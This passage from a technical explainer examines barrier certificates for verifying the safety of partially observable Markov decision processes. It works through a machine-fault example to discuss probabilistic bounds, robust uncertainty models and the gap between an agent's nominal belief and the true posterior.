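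The strict inequality also affects the follow-up's optimization problems for finding V. One of them includes a constant c > 0 to enforce the strict decrease, so no polynomial can satisfy it. Ahmadi and colleagues use another, without c, for a small advertising example in which the hidden state is a viewer's level of interest. They require V to fall at each step by at least p(b) · (γ − V(b)), where γ is the level that defines the enclosure and p is a fixed function that is positive at every belief except certainty that interest is high.

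This brings the difficulty back, because V cannot fall at a belief where it is already lowest, so p(b) · (γ − V(b)) must be zero there. If p is positive at that belief, γ equals the minimum of V. If p is zero, the agent is certain of high interest, and V must also be at its minimum at the next belief, where the agent is no longer certain and p is positive. In both cases γ equals the minimum of V, so the enclosure contains only beliefs where V takes that value. Since the enclosure must contain every reachable belief, V would have to be the same at all of them. A polynomial of degree three, the highest reported for this example, is unlikely to satisfy this unless it is constant. The plotted enclosures probably came from a program that differs from the printed one.

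### Does it help to split the certificate by action?

The third condition must hold for every action, so it becomes long when a POMDP has many actions. In the 2019 follow-up, Ahmadi and colleagues propose finding a separate function B_a for each action a. They say that a user can search for these functions independently or in parallel and then combine them in a weighted average.

However, the theorem requires that each B_a not increase under any action a′, including actions other than a. Together with the other two conditions, this makes each B_a a complete certificate, so the user can stop once one search succeeds. Each search is also no smaller than the original. With ten actions, the divided version has ten searches, each with conditions for all ten actions, as in the original search. The journal version contains the same result.

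It would be unsound to make the searches smaller by letting B_a increase under actions other than a. Even with separate proofs for pushing and for turning the key, the robot at the locked door could still fall down the stairs.

The follow-up divides the search for V by action in the same way, and here using several functions can at least improve the result. Each V_a gives a set that contains all reachable beliefs, so the reachable beliefs lie in the overlap of these sets, which may be smaller than any single set. The improvement comes from the sets having different shapes, so five functions unrelated to particular actions would work just as well.

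In the original method for hybrid systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function for each mode and add conditions that connect the functions when the mode changes. For the machine, let the function be x − 0.22 if the last action was "drive" and x − 0.08 if it was "reset". Both are negative at the start. From any belief up to 0.22, a drive leads to a belief of at most 0.214 and a reset to at most 0.076, so the function that applies after the step is negative again. This also proves that the belief is below 0.08 after every reset. However, the functions depend on each other, so we have to search for them together.

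Averaging causes a different problem in the 2018 paper, where Ahmadi and colleagues want to show that a design meets both the safety requirement and the cost limit. They consider a certificate B_s for safety and a certificate B_o for cost. Together, these already prove that both requirements are met, but the paper also discusses merging them into one function that is positive on both unsafe sets. One option is to take the larger of the two values at each belief. This works because the larger value is positive if either value is, and it cannot increase if neither does.

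The other option, which they adopt, is a weighted average, but this can fail at a belief that breaks the safety limit and has a low cost. If B_s is 1 and B_o is −3 at that belief, the equal-weight average is −1, so the belief counts as acceptable. This cannot happen when the functions are divided by action, because they are all positive on the same unsafe set.

### When the search fails

Finding a barrier certificate proves that the system is safe. A search usually covers only a template, such as all polynomials up to a given degree. If it finds no certificate, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and have a certificate outside the template.

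The probability of safety that a certificate guarantees can depend heavily on its template. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2025) gives an example with a noisy one-dimensional system. For the same system, the guaranteed minimum probability is 0.6% with polynomials of degree three, 10.8% with degree six and 38.9% with degree ten.

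Comparing certificates to inductive invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every step preserves, helps explain the difficulty. A property can hold throughout every run without being inductive. Suppose the machine follows the policy "drive while x is below 0.1, otherwise reset", with failure rates of exactly 0.05 and 0.02. The belief then never exceeds 0.165, but this property is not inductive, because a belief of 0.099 satisfies it and a drive with an alarm raises that belief to 0.172.

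The belief never equals 0.099 in any run. After a reset, the belief is at most 0.072. After a drive, it is at most 0.034 if the machine is silent and at least 0.136 if the alarm sounds. A proof must include some of these facts.

One way to include it is k-induction, a technique from hardware and software verification. With k = 2, the user assumes that the property holds for two successive beliefs and proves it for the next. In the example, if the second belief is at least 0.1, the agent resets. Otherwise the belief is at most 0.072, and a drive takes it to at most 0.163. The property holds in both cases, and checking the first two beliefs directly completes the proof. Another way is to use several functions together as one certificate, so that each can be simpler. Oumer and colleagues combine the two techniques.

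### Does every safe system have a certificate?

A converse theorem guarantees a certificate for every safe system of some class. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) begins with systems that have finitely many states. In its example, state 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe, and the system can move from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate assigns each state a number that must not increase along any move. This forces B₄ ≤ B₂ ≤ B₁, so B₄ cannot be positive while B₁ is negative, as a certificate requires, and no certificate exists. If the last move runs from 4 to 2 instead, state 4 becomes unreachable and B₄ can be arbitrarily large, so a certificate exists.

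Prajna and Rantzer show that a finite system has a certificate exactly when it is safe. The search for the numbers is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions limit those of the first. Here the dual problem is to send one unit of flow from the starting state to the unsafe state along the allowed moves. By the duality theorem, if there is no certificate, such a flow exists. Any such flow contains a path from the start to the unsafe state, so the system is unsafe.

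They then prove a similar theorem for systems that follow a differential equation, with the additional assumption that some smooth function strictly decreases along every path in the region under study. The assumption fails if the region contains an equilibrium, a state where the system stays put, for the same reason that V cannot strictly decrease at x = 0.210. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting out a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, which preserves the safety result under certain conditions. The assumption holds automatically if every path leaves a neighborhood of the region within some fixed time.

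This theorem does not cover the belief system, which moves in steps and has actions, observations and unknown probabilities. But with a fixed t* and no restriction on the form of B, we can construct a certificate directly. Suppose the requirement is that x ≤ λ at time t*. Take the highest belief that any continuation from x at time t can produce at time t*, and let W(t, x) be that belief minus λ. At time t*, W is x − λ, which is positive exactly on the unsafe set. W cannot increase during a run, because each step only narrows the possible continuations. W is negative at the start if the worst run ends below λ. The same construction works with more than two states, using the highest belief in any unsafe state.

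For example, a limit of 0.2 holds for the machine at t* = 2, since the worst belief after two steps is 0.192. W starts at −0.008 and proves that the limit holds at t* = 2, even though an alarm at every step takes the belief past 0.2 at the third step.

W is continuous if the belief update is continuous, which is the case when no observation has probability zero. Raising W slightly and subtracting a small amount at each step then makes all three conditions hold by a positive amount. By the Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can approximate a continuous function arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set, so some polynomial also satisfies the conditions. So a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system is safe by some margin, even if the unknown probabilities can change from step to step.

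This existence result does little to help someone whose search has failed. Computing W means finding the worst of all continuations, which is the problem the certificate was meant to avoid. The argument also gives no upper limit on the polynomial's degree, so a search that fails at degree three may still succeed at degree ten.

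## What does a certificate say about the chance of failure?

The machine's certificate guarantees that an agent which updates its belief correctly never puts the probability x of a fault above 0.22. An engineer would usually rather know how often such machines fail, and the word "risk" can refer to any of three probabilities:

- the belief in a fault after one particular history of actions, alarms and silences
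- the overall probability that the machine is faulty at time t, averaged over everything the agent might have heard
- the probability that the machine is faulty at least once between time 0 and time t

Ahmadi and colleagues define safety in words as keeping the probability of reaching an unsafe state below a constant, which sounds like the third. But their formal problem and theorem concern the first, because they limit the belief at time t* after every possible history.

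### The average belief is the overall probability

The second probability is the average of the first. If P(h) is the probability of history h and b_h is the belief after it, then

P(faulty at time t) = Σ_h P(h) · b_h(faulty)

For example, suppose the agent drives once from x = 0.05 with θ = 0.05. It hears an alarm with probability 0.223, which gives a belief of about 0.155, and silence with probability 0.777, which gives about 0.030. The average of the two beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.0575, the same as the predicted fault probability before the observation.

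A limit that holds after every history therefore also holds for the overall probability, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. But the limit can be far too high as an estimate of that probability. If the agent keeps driving, the overall fault probability p changes to 0.05 + 0.15p at each step and settles at 0.05 / 0.85, or about 0.059. The certified limit of 0.22 is nearly four times as high. A tighter certificate would barely help, because an unbroken run of alarms, though very rare, takes the belief to 0.210.

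The converse fails, since some histories can lead to a belief of 0.2 even when the overall probability is 0.059. But the overall probability does limit how common such histories are. By Markov's inequality, if the overall probability is p, the belief is at least λ with probability at most p/λ. After one drive, the belief is therefore 0.15 or more with probability at most 0.0575 / 0.15, or about 0.38. The actual probability is 0.223, which is the probability of an alarm.

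### Faulty now or faulty at some point

Most of the machine's faults clear by themselves, so it can be working at time 10 even if it failed earlier. Under constant driving, it works at every time from 0 to 10 with probability 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. The probability of at least one fault is therefore about 0.43, but the probability of a fault at time 10 is only 0.059.

If the unsafe states are absorbing, meaning that the system can never leave them, the chance of being unsafe at time t equals the chance of having been unsafe at any point up to t. For example, a rover that has fallen off a cliff is still at the bottom at time t. A bound at the last step therefore covers the whole run.

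A modeller can also alter the model so that faults are permanent. This doesn't change the probability of a first fault by time t, because the altered model differs from the original only after that fault. However, it makes the limit on every history much harder to meet. With permanent faults, successive alarms raise the belief in a fault from 0.05 to 0.245, 0.542 and 0.795, and then toward 1, although the overall probability of a fault by the third step is only about 0.19.

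Without absorbing states, we can get an upper bound on the probability of failure by adding up the probabilities of being unsafe at each time. For constant driving from time 0 to time 10, the sum is about 0.64, while the true probability is 0.43. The sum is too high because it counts a run once for each time at which the machine is faulty. If we know only the certificate's bounds on the belief, the sum exceeds 1 by time 5 and is useless as a bound, while the true probability of a fault by then is about 0.26.

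Using only limits on the belief in failure at each time, no general formula can give a tighter bound on the overall chance of failure than their sum. For example, suppose a device gives no signals and fails exactly once in ten steps, with each step equally likely. The belief in a failure is 0.1 at every step, and these add up to 1, which is the true chance that the device fails.

### A better sensor fails the test

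Suppose the engineer replaces the alarm with one that sounds with probability 0.95 if the machine is faulty and 0.05 if it is working. The machine itself is unchanged. After one drive from x = 0.05, the predicted fault probability is still 0.0575, but an alarm now raises the belief to

0.95 × 0.0575 / (0.95 × 0.0575 + 0.05 × 0.9425) ≈ 0.54

This breaks the limit of 0.22 in a single step, so no certificate for that limit exists any more. Under constant driving, the machine is exactly as likely to be faulty as before.

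| Sensor | Highest belief after one drive | Highest belief in the long run | Long-run probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Original | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.059 |
| Better | 0.537 | 0.795 | 0.059 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0.059 |

The pattern holds for any fixed sequence of actions. A more informative sensor splits each belief into several whose average is the original, so the highest belief stays the same or rises. Without a sensor, a limit on the belief after every history is a limit on the overall probability of the unsafe state. If the sensor is perfect, every belief is 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 requires that the unsafe state never occur.

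The Mars rover example in the 2018 paper is an instance of this last case. Ahmadi and colleagues want the probability of falling off a sand dune to be less than 10%, and express this as a limit of 0.1 on the belief in a slipping state. But they assume that the rover can observe its own position. Its belief that it is in one of the slippery squares is then either 0 or 1, so if the limit must hold after every history, a limit of 0.1 is equivalent to a limit of 0.

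### When should a limit hold after every history?

A policy can meet a limit on average cost while acting recklessly in some runs, if good luck in other runs keeps the average low enough. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and crossing rocks incurs a cost of 10 for wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

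The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 otherwise. The average is 5, so the plan that earns the most takes tunnel A whatever the sensor shows. Half the time, the sensor indicates rocks and the rover still takes tunnel A, at an expected cost of 8, when it could have taken the other tunnel at no cost. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

They fix this by applying the limit after every reachable history. The expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must not exceed 5, so a rover whose sensor indicates rocks has to take tunnel B. They consider it too strict to require every run to stay within the limit, because that would rule out tunnel A even after an encouraging reading, when a 20% chance of rocks remains.

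*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies a related rule for agents that can see the state. After every reachable history, the expected future cost must stay below a limit that depends only on the current state, regardless of the cost already accumulated. Gan and Mandal argue that a robot entering a narrow passage near people should keep its collision risk low from that point on, even if the average risk calculated when it set out was low.

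This rule can require memory even when the agent sees the full state. In Gan and Mandal's example, a process starts in one of two states and then always moves to the same third state, where an action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the second, so the agent may take the action only if it remembers starting in the second. Finding even an approximately best policy that ignores history is NP-hard. If the policy may use history, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one with a reward as close as desired to the best, with an arbitrarily small violation of each limit.

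Both rules apply to costs that the agent can still influence after an observation. The 2018 requirement applies to the belief immediately after the observation, before the agent can respond. If the better sensor sounds an alarm, the machine is probably already faulty, and no action can undo that.

A limit on the predicted fault probability after the next action would avoid the problem. If the failure rates take their highest values, that prediction at x = 0.54 is about 0.13 for "drive" and 0.04 for "reset". An agent with a limit of 0.06 would reset and satisfy the requirement. Under this rule the better sensor is an advantage, because the agent has to reset on fewer than a tenth of all steps. With the original sensor, it has to reset on about a fifth, mostly because of false alarms.

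Sometimes, though, a high belief is itself the harm. Ahmadi and colleagues mention their earlier use of barrier certificates for privacy. If the belief belongs to an eavesdropper trying to learn a secret, limiting it after every history makes sense, and better information for the eavesdropper really is worse. By contrast, the owner of a thousand machines who pays for each hour of downtime cares about the overall probability of failure.

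### Certificates that bound a probability

A barrier certificate can also bound the probability of failure rather than rule failure out. In the standard version, as Oumer and colleagues describe it, B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set and does not increase on average from any safe state. A process with this last property is a supermartingale, like the fortune of a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable. If B starts at 0.2, the probability of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most 0.2, because B is at least 1 there and never negative, so a higher probability would push its average above 0.2.

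Computing an average requires the probability of each observation, which the switched system omits. The analysis therefore has to return to the belief MDP, where the average next belief is the predicted fault probability.

A condition that must hold for all time is often too strict. With the better sensor and constant driving, an alarm is certain to sound eventually, and each alarm raises the belief above 0.5. The probability that the belief ever reaches 0.5 is therefore 1, so no certificate can prove a lower probability.

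For a fixed number of steps T, B may instead rise by up to c per step on average. The bound then becomes

P(the unsafe set is reached within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

The bound follows from stopping each run as soon as B reaches 1, or after T steps if it never does. The average of B at the stopping time is at most B(x₀) + cT. Every run that reaches the unsafe set within T steps is stopped with B at least 1, and B is never negative, so the fraction of such runs cannot exceed this average. Functions like B are called c-martingales. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, trace them to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Steinhardt and Tedrake in 2012.

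For the better sensor, let the unsafe set be all beliefs of at least 0.5, and let B(x) = 2x. After a drive with θ = 0.05, the average next belief is 0.05 + 0.15x, so the average of B is 0.1 + 0.3x. B therefore increases on average by 0.1 − 1.7x, which is at most 0.1. B starts at 0.1, so the probability of reaching a belief of 0.5 within five steps is at most 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6. Over ten steps, the bound is 1.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

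The same bounds hold under any policy, because the predicted fault probability is lower after a reset. They assume that the agent computes its belief with the true probabilities.

This bounds only how often the agent becomes alarmed. To bound how often the machine fails, we can apply the method to its hidden condition, with B = 1 if it is faulty and B = 0 if it is working. A working machine fails with probability 0.05 at each step, so c = 0.05, and the initial average of B is also 0.05. The probability of at least one fault from time 0 to time 5 is at most 0.30, compared with the true value of 0.26. If the policy reacts to what the agent hears, B generally has to depend on both the hidden condition and the belief, because together they determine what happens next.

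### Tighter bounds

The bound B(x₀) + cT grows by c at every step, although 2x rises by 0.1 on average only when x is zero. Above about 0.06, it falls on average. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, begin with a more general condition that takes account of this. It requires

average of the next B ≤ B(x)/α + β

at every safe state, where α is at least 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1, this is the condition above, and β is the same as c. A larger α means that B also shrinks in proportion to its size. As long as 1/α + β is at least 1, the bound is

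B(x₀)/α^T + β · (1 + 1/α + … + 1/α^(T−1))

For the machine, 1/α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 are valid, because 0.1 + 0.3x never exceeds 0.1 + 1.8x. The bound becomes 1 − 0.9^(T+1), which is about 0.47 for five steps and 0.69 for ten, so the same B = 2x gives an informative bound even for ten steps.

Chen and colleagues explain the bound using dynamic programming, which can compute the exact probability of failure backwards from the last step. An unsafe state has the value 1, and a safe state has the average value of its possible next states. The certificate bounds these values from above at every step without computing them.

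The bound must stay at or above 1 on the unsafe set at every stage. The older conditions guarantee this by requiring 1/α + β to be at least 1. This works even if B is exactly 1 on the unsafe set, but the requirement can be unnecessary if B is much larger there. Chen and colleagues instead check directly that the bound is at least 1 at each unsafe state. They need to check only the first and last stages, because the bound either rises or falls throughout. Their conditions allow α to be any positive number and β to be negative.

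The change does not help with B(x) = 2x. This function equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe set, and there the new check reduces to the old requirement. Chen and colleagues' experiments also gave mixed results. In one, a number is multiplied at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5, and it must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps, which it fails to do with probability about 0.232. The new conditions gave tighter bounds than c-martingales and worked for every value of α tested, while the older conditions worked for only some. In the other experiment, a random walk over 20 steps, the new and old bounds were identical.

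A high upper bound on the probability of failure can mean either that the system is dangerous or that the certificate is poor. Xue and colleagues reverse the inequalities of Chen and colleagues to obtain a lower bound. In the machine example, a step function that equals 1 for beliefs of at least 0.5 and 0 below is enough. Whatever the current belief, a drive with θ = 0.05 leads to an alarm with probability at least 0.095. With a drive at every step, the belief therefore reaches 0.5 within T steps with probability at least 1 − 0.905^T.

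| Steps | Lower bound | True probability | Upper bound with α | Upper bound with c only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | none |

The bound that Xue and colleagues obtain also depends heavily on the degree of the polynomials they search for. In one example, a random walk starts at −0.9, moves by a random amount between −1 and 1 at each step, and fails if it rises above zero within ten steps. They could prove nothing about the probability of failure with degree two, but with degree fourteen they proved that it is at least 0.486. The simulated value was about 0.521. In a population model run for 50 steps, degree twelve gave a lower bound of 0.180, close to the simulated 0.186. An earlier method that requires bounded functions gave only 0.056 with the same degree.

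### Must a certificate exist if the probability is low enough?

Researchers have also recently looked for conditions that some certificate can meet whenever the system satisfies the required probability. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, study the probability that a system reaches a target before it becomes unsafe, with no time limit. They build on *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024), which gave such conditions for a single starting state.

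Those conditions use a function v and a discount factor γ below 1. v is at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on the unsafe set. Elsewhere, v(x) is at most γ times the average value of v at the next step. If v is at least ε at the start, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least ε. Conversely, if the true probability exceeds ε, some v and γ meet the conditions with v at least ε at the start. One valid choice for v(x) is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps from x to the target and runs that never reach it safely contribute 0 to the average. As γ approaches 1, this average approaches the true probability.

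The converse is harder to prove for a range of starting states, because each state may need its own γ, and these values could come arbitrarily close to 1. Xue and Ong prove that one γ works for every starting state if the set of starting states is closed and bounded, every state in it exceeds ε, the safe and target sets are open, and the next state depends continuously on the current one for each fixed value of the random disturbance.

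The machine's belief does not meet the last condition. The probability of an alarm depends on x, so if we represent chance by a random number drawn in advance, a small change in x can turn silence into an alarm and make the next belief jump. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a certificate for a range of starting beliefs, although the result for one starting belief does not require continuity.

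*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for systems that change continuously over a fixed time limit. It derives them from a differential equation whose solution is the exact probability of staying safe. Like the function W in the deterministic theorem, this solution proves that a certificate exists but does not make one easier to find.

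## What does robustness cover when the agent's model is uncertain?

The third condition of the 2018 theorem must hold for every θ in Θ at every step. θ can change between steps, so a certificate also covers a machine whose failure rate under "drive" is 0.02 at one step and 0.05 at the next. It also covers a rate that depends on earlier events, such as one that rises after three silences in a row.

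An engineer who thinks the rate is constant but unknown can rely on the certificate, since a constant rate is one of the possibilities it covers. However, a limit may hold for every constant rate and still have no certificate.

### One unknown value, or a new one at every step?

Research on robust decision-making often treats uncertainty as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent, called nature, who picks the probabilities. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes two versions of the game from a 2005 paper by Iyengar. Under static uncertainty, the opponent must use the same probabilities whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state. Under dynamic uncertainty, the opponent may choose new ones each time. This extra freedom can lower the reward a policy guarantees but never raise it. Iyengar still focused on the dynamic version, because computing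 the best policy for the static one is NP-hard.

If the agent can see the state, the two versions often give the same result. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates Iyengar's lemma that they coincide when the probabilities for different states and actions are independent and both players react only to the current state. The opponent then gains nothing by changing a choice that was already the worst for the agent.

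Under partial observability, the agent usually needs memory, and the opponent can exploit this. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a small robust POMDP in which the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ under static uncertainty and 65½ under dynamic uncertainty. The reward is lower under dynamic uncertainty because the opponent can react to earlier observations.

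A delivery drone can face both fixed and changing uncertainty. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but fixed probability, while wind changes the probabilities over time. In an intermediate case, a city may try several positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones before it settles on one, after which the probability of detection is fixed.

The distinction doesn't matter for the machine under arbitrary switching, because the worst run has θ = 0.05 at every step. But it matters under the policy "drive while x is below 0.1, otherwise reset" if the agent somehow knows the correct belief x.

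Suppose the limit on the belief is 0.17. To exceed it, the agent must drive from a belief just below 0.1 while θ is above about 0.0488. If θ is always that high, the belief is never just below 0.1. A drive followed by an alarm takes it above 0.13, so the agent resets, and after a reset the belief is at most 0.072. The limit therefore holds for every constant θ, but it can be exceeded if θ changes. For example, two drives with alarms at θ = 0.02 bring the belief to 0.098. The agent drives again, and a third alarm at θ = 0.05 takes the belief to 0.172.

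No certificate of the 2018 kind can prove the limit of 0.17, even for an engineer who knows that θ is constant. One remedy is to let B depend on θ as well and require

B(t, f_a(b, θ, z), θ) ≤ B(t − 1, b, θ)

Because the same θ appears on both sides, this condition only compares beliefs along runs with a constant θ. The drawback is that B has an additional variable for every unknown probability.

### Who chooses first?

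The order in which the players choose can matter even more. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, the opponent picks a single probability that affects two actions, a and b. If the opponent sees the agent's action before choosing, it picks 0.1 against a and 0.9 against b, and the agent gets 30. If the opponent has to commit first, its best choice is 0.5, and an agent that picks each action half the time gets 150.

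A barrier certificate covers every combination of action and θ, including the worst θ for each action. It therefore corresponds to the order less favourable to the agent, in which the opponent chooses θ after seeing the action, so acting unpredictably does not improve the guarantee.

Bovy and colleagues classified existing algorithms for robust POMDPs and found only two combinations of assumptions. Some algorithms assume static uncertainty with the opponent choosing first, and the others assume dynamic uncertainty with the agent choosing first. Saghafian defined the problem with a fixed unknown model but solved the dynamic version. An engineer who applies the 2018 theorem to a machine with a constant failure rate makes much the same substitution.

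Bovy and colleagues also showed that every robust POMDP corresponds to a partially observable stochastic game, a well-studied model in which each player may have limited information. They used this to prove that a best policy exists for any fixed number of steps. It remained open whether the same kind of equilibrium exists for an infinite run with discounted rewards. For goals such as safety, Latha and colleagues showed how to turn such games into robust POMDPs, so solving robust POMDPs is, up to a polynomial factor, as hard as solving the games.

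### An opponent who knows more than the agent

In these games, the opponent may know things the agent does not. Suppose the machine fails with probability 0.02 when it is cold and 0.05 when it is hot, and the agent cannot measure the temperature. The agent's correct belief then averages over the two temperatures, so it does not come from any single setting of the machine.

The certificate still applies. If the machine is working, the probability that it fails next, given everything the agent has heard, is a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.05. This average lies inside the interval, so the belief changes exactly as it would for some allowed θ.

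The same argument covers an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and learns from experience. If the agent initially considers θ = 0.02 and θ = 0.05 equally likely, it predicts a fault probability of about 0.043 after one drive, and an alarm raises this probability to about 0.119. The probability stays below the certified 0.22 whatever the agent learns afterwards.

This argument requires Θ to be convex, so that it contains every average of its members. The probabilities for different states must also be independent, because the hidden information may lead to a different average in each state.

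### Independent intervals

This kind of independence is called rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) distinguishes several forms. In the most common one, (s,a)-rectangularity, the opponent chooses the probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Under s-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for each state, so the probabilities for two actions in the same state may be linked. Under r-rectangularity, the probabilities are built from a few underlying factors that the opponent chooses independently. One such factor, like the age of a motor, might affect many transitions at once.

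Researchers usually assume rectangularity because it lets them solve the problem one state at a time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the set of probabilities has to be rectangular if dynamic programming must work for all possible rewards, starting distributions and discount factors.

The proof of the 2018 theorem works for any set Θ, rectangular or not, provided that one member of Θ describes each step of the belief. But Ahmadi and colleagues use a box, in which all the intervals vary independently, so it can include combinations of values that never occur together.

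Suppose a thicker lubricant makes the machine fail more often under "drive" and less often under "reset", so that φ falls linearly from 0.02 to 0 as θ rises from 0.02 to 0.05. For any fixed lubricant, the belief after a reset is then at most 0.067. The box also allows θ = 0.05 with φ = 0.02, which gives a belief of up to 0.075. Every real machine would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.07 after every reset, but the box includes values that violate it.

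### Probabilities that do not add up to one

The box also contains invalid combinations, in which the transition probabilities from a state do not add up to one. The belief update still turns them into what looks like a proper belief, because it normalizes the result to sum to one.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and the agent has no sensor. In a valid model, the belief in the first state is at most 0.5. The box also allows probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, and normalizing them gives a belief of 0.556 in the first state. If the limit on this belief is 0.52, every valid model is safe, but no certificate exists for the box.

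Transition probabilities that don't add up to 1 can also skew the agent's belief about which state it came from. Suppose the agent considers two current states equally likely, and the transition probabilities out of them add up to 0.6 and 1.5. The update then gives the successors of the second state 2.5 times as much weight as those of the first, although no observation favours either state.

The remedy is to require, for every state q and action a, that

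Σ_{q′} T(q, a, q′) = 1

An engineer can make the probabilities sum to one by replacing one of them with one minus the sum of the others, while keeping its interval as a constraint. The machine's model already has this form, since the machine keeps working with probability 1 − θ. The corrected set is smaller than the box and still convex, and the probabilities for different states and actions remain independent. In the example without a sensor, the limit of 0.52 now has a certificate.

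### The agent cannot compute the true posterior

In the 2018 theorem, the belief is the true posterior, computed by Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities. An agent that does not know θ can act only on the belief it computes from its nominal model.

When a policy is given, Ahmadi and colleagues use one variable, b, for both the true posterior and the belief that the policy takes as input. Their equations therefore describe an agent that knows θ at every step. Their Mars rover follows a policy designed for nominal probabilities, so modeling it requires a separate variable for each belief.

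In the machine example, suppose the agent assumes a failure rate of 0.02 under both actions, but the true rate under "drive" is 0.05. The agent keeps driving and hears only alarms.

| Alarms in a row | Nominal belief | True posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.204 |
| Never-ending | 0.111 | 0.210 |

Suppose the agent now follows the rule "reset if the belief is above 0.15, otherwise drive". If the rule used the true posterior, the agent would reset after the first alarm. It would drive only when the true posterior was at most 0.15, so the true posterior could not exceed 0.19, and an analyst could prove a limit of 0.2. But the rule uses the agent's nominal belief, which never exceeds 0.111, so the agent keeps driving and the third alarm pushes the true posterior above 0.2.

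A lower threshold can make the rule fire, but still too late. Under "drive while the belief is below 0.1, otherwise reset", the nominal belief reaches 0.1 only at the third alarm, when the true posterior is already 0.204. This policy therefore satisfies the limit of 0.2 if it uses the true posterior, but violates it if it uses the nominal belief.

### Tracking both beliefs

A sound analysis of a nominal policy has to follow both beliefs. Let x̂ be the nominal belief, x the true posterior and θ̂ the assumed value of θ. The joint system is

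x̂_t = f_a(x̂_{t−1}, θ̂, z_t)

x_t = f_a(x_{t−1}, θ_t, z_t)

where the policy chooses a from x̂_{t−1}. Both beliefs change with the same action and observation, but only x determines whether the system is unsafe. The certificate becomes a function B(t, x̂, x), and its conditions must hold for every allowed θ_t.

With this system, we can find a threshold that works. Suppose the agent drives while its nominal belief is below 0.08 and otherwise resets. The two beliefs then always satisfy one row of this table:

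| Nominal belief x̂ | True posterior x | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.02 | At most 0.038 | Drive |
| From 0.05 to just below 0.08 | At most 0.151 | Drive |
| From 0.08 to 0.097 | At most 0.191 | Reset |

Both beliefs start at 0.05, which satisfies the second row. From there, a drive followed by an alarm takes x̂ to at least 0.082 and x to at most 0.191, as in the third row. If the machine is silent instead, x̂ drops below 0.02 and x to at most 0.038, as in the first row. After a reset, an alarm leads back to the second row and silence leads to the first. After a drive from the first row, an alarm leads to the second row and silence leads back to the first.

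No run leaves the table, so the true posterior never exceeds 0.191 and stays within the limit of 0.2, even if the real failure rates change at every step within their intervals.

A function of x alone could not prove this, because the agent's next action depends on x̂. An analyst who looked only at x would have to allow for a drive at every step, which gives 0.210 again.

This requires a larger search. With ten states, a belief has nine free numbers, since the tenth follows from the others. The joint system has 18. A general polynomial of degree four has 715 coefficients with nine variables and 7,315 with 18, before time is included. The number rises further if B also has to depend on θ to use the fact that the model is constant.

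### Two ways to avoid the larger system

This problem does not arise under arbitrary switching, because the guarantee holds whichever belief the agent uses to choose its actions, and whether or not it computes that belief correctly. The certificate for the limit of 0.22 therefore bounds the true posterior even if the agent wrongly assumes θ = 0.02. It also bounds the nominal belief, since 0.02 is one of the allowed values of θ.

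For this machine, the agent can instead assume the highest failure rates, 0.05 and 0.02. The belief in a fault always rises with the failure rates and with the previous belief, so the nominal belief is never below the true posterior. With this model, the rule "reset if the belief is above 0.15, otherwise drive" does keep the true posterior below 0.2.

In a larger POMDP, there may be no single worst model. A higher probability of one kind of damage can make an observation look like evidence against another kind, so a model that overestimates the first risk may underestimate the second. The agent can then track a set of beliefs that contains every possible true posterior.

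### Tracking a set of beliefs

In the master's thesis *The Underlying Belief Model of Uncertain Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bovy (2023) worked out how to compute such a set. Each possible θ leads to a different posterior, so after one uncertain step, a single probability distribution no longer describes what the agent knows. Bovy replaces it with a convex polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. In the machine example, the polytope is an interval. If x starts at 0.05, the interval runs from 0.082 to 0.155 after one drive and an alarm.

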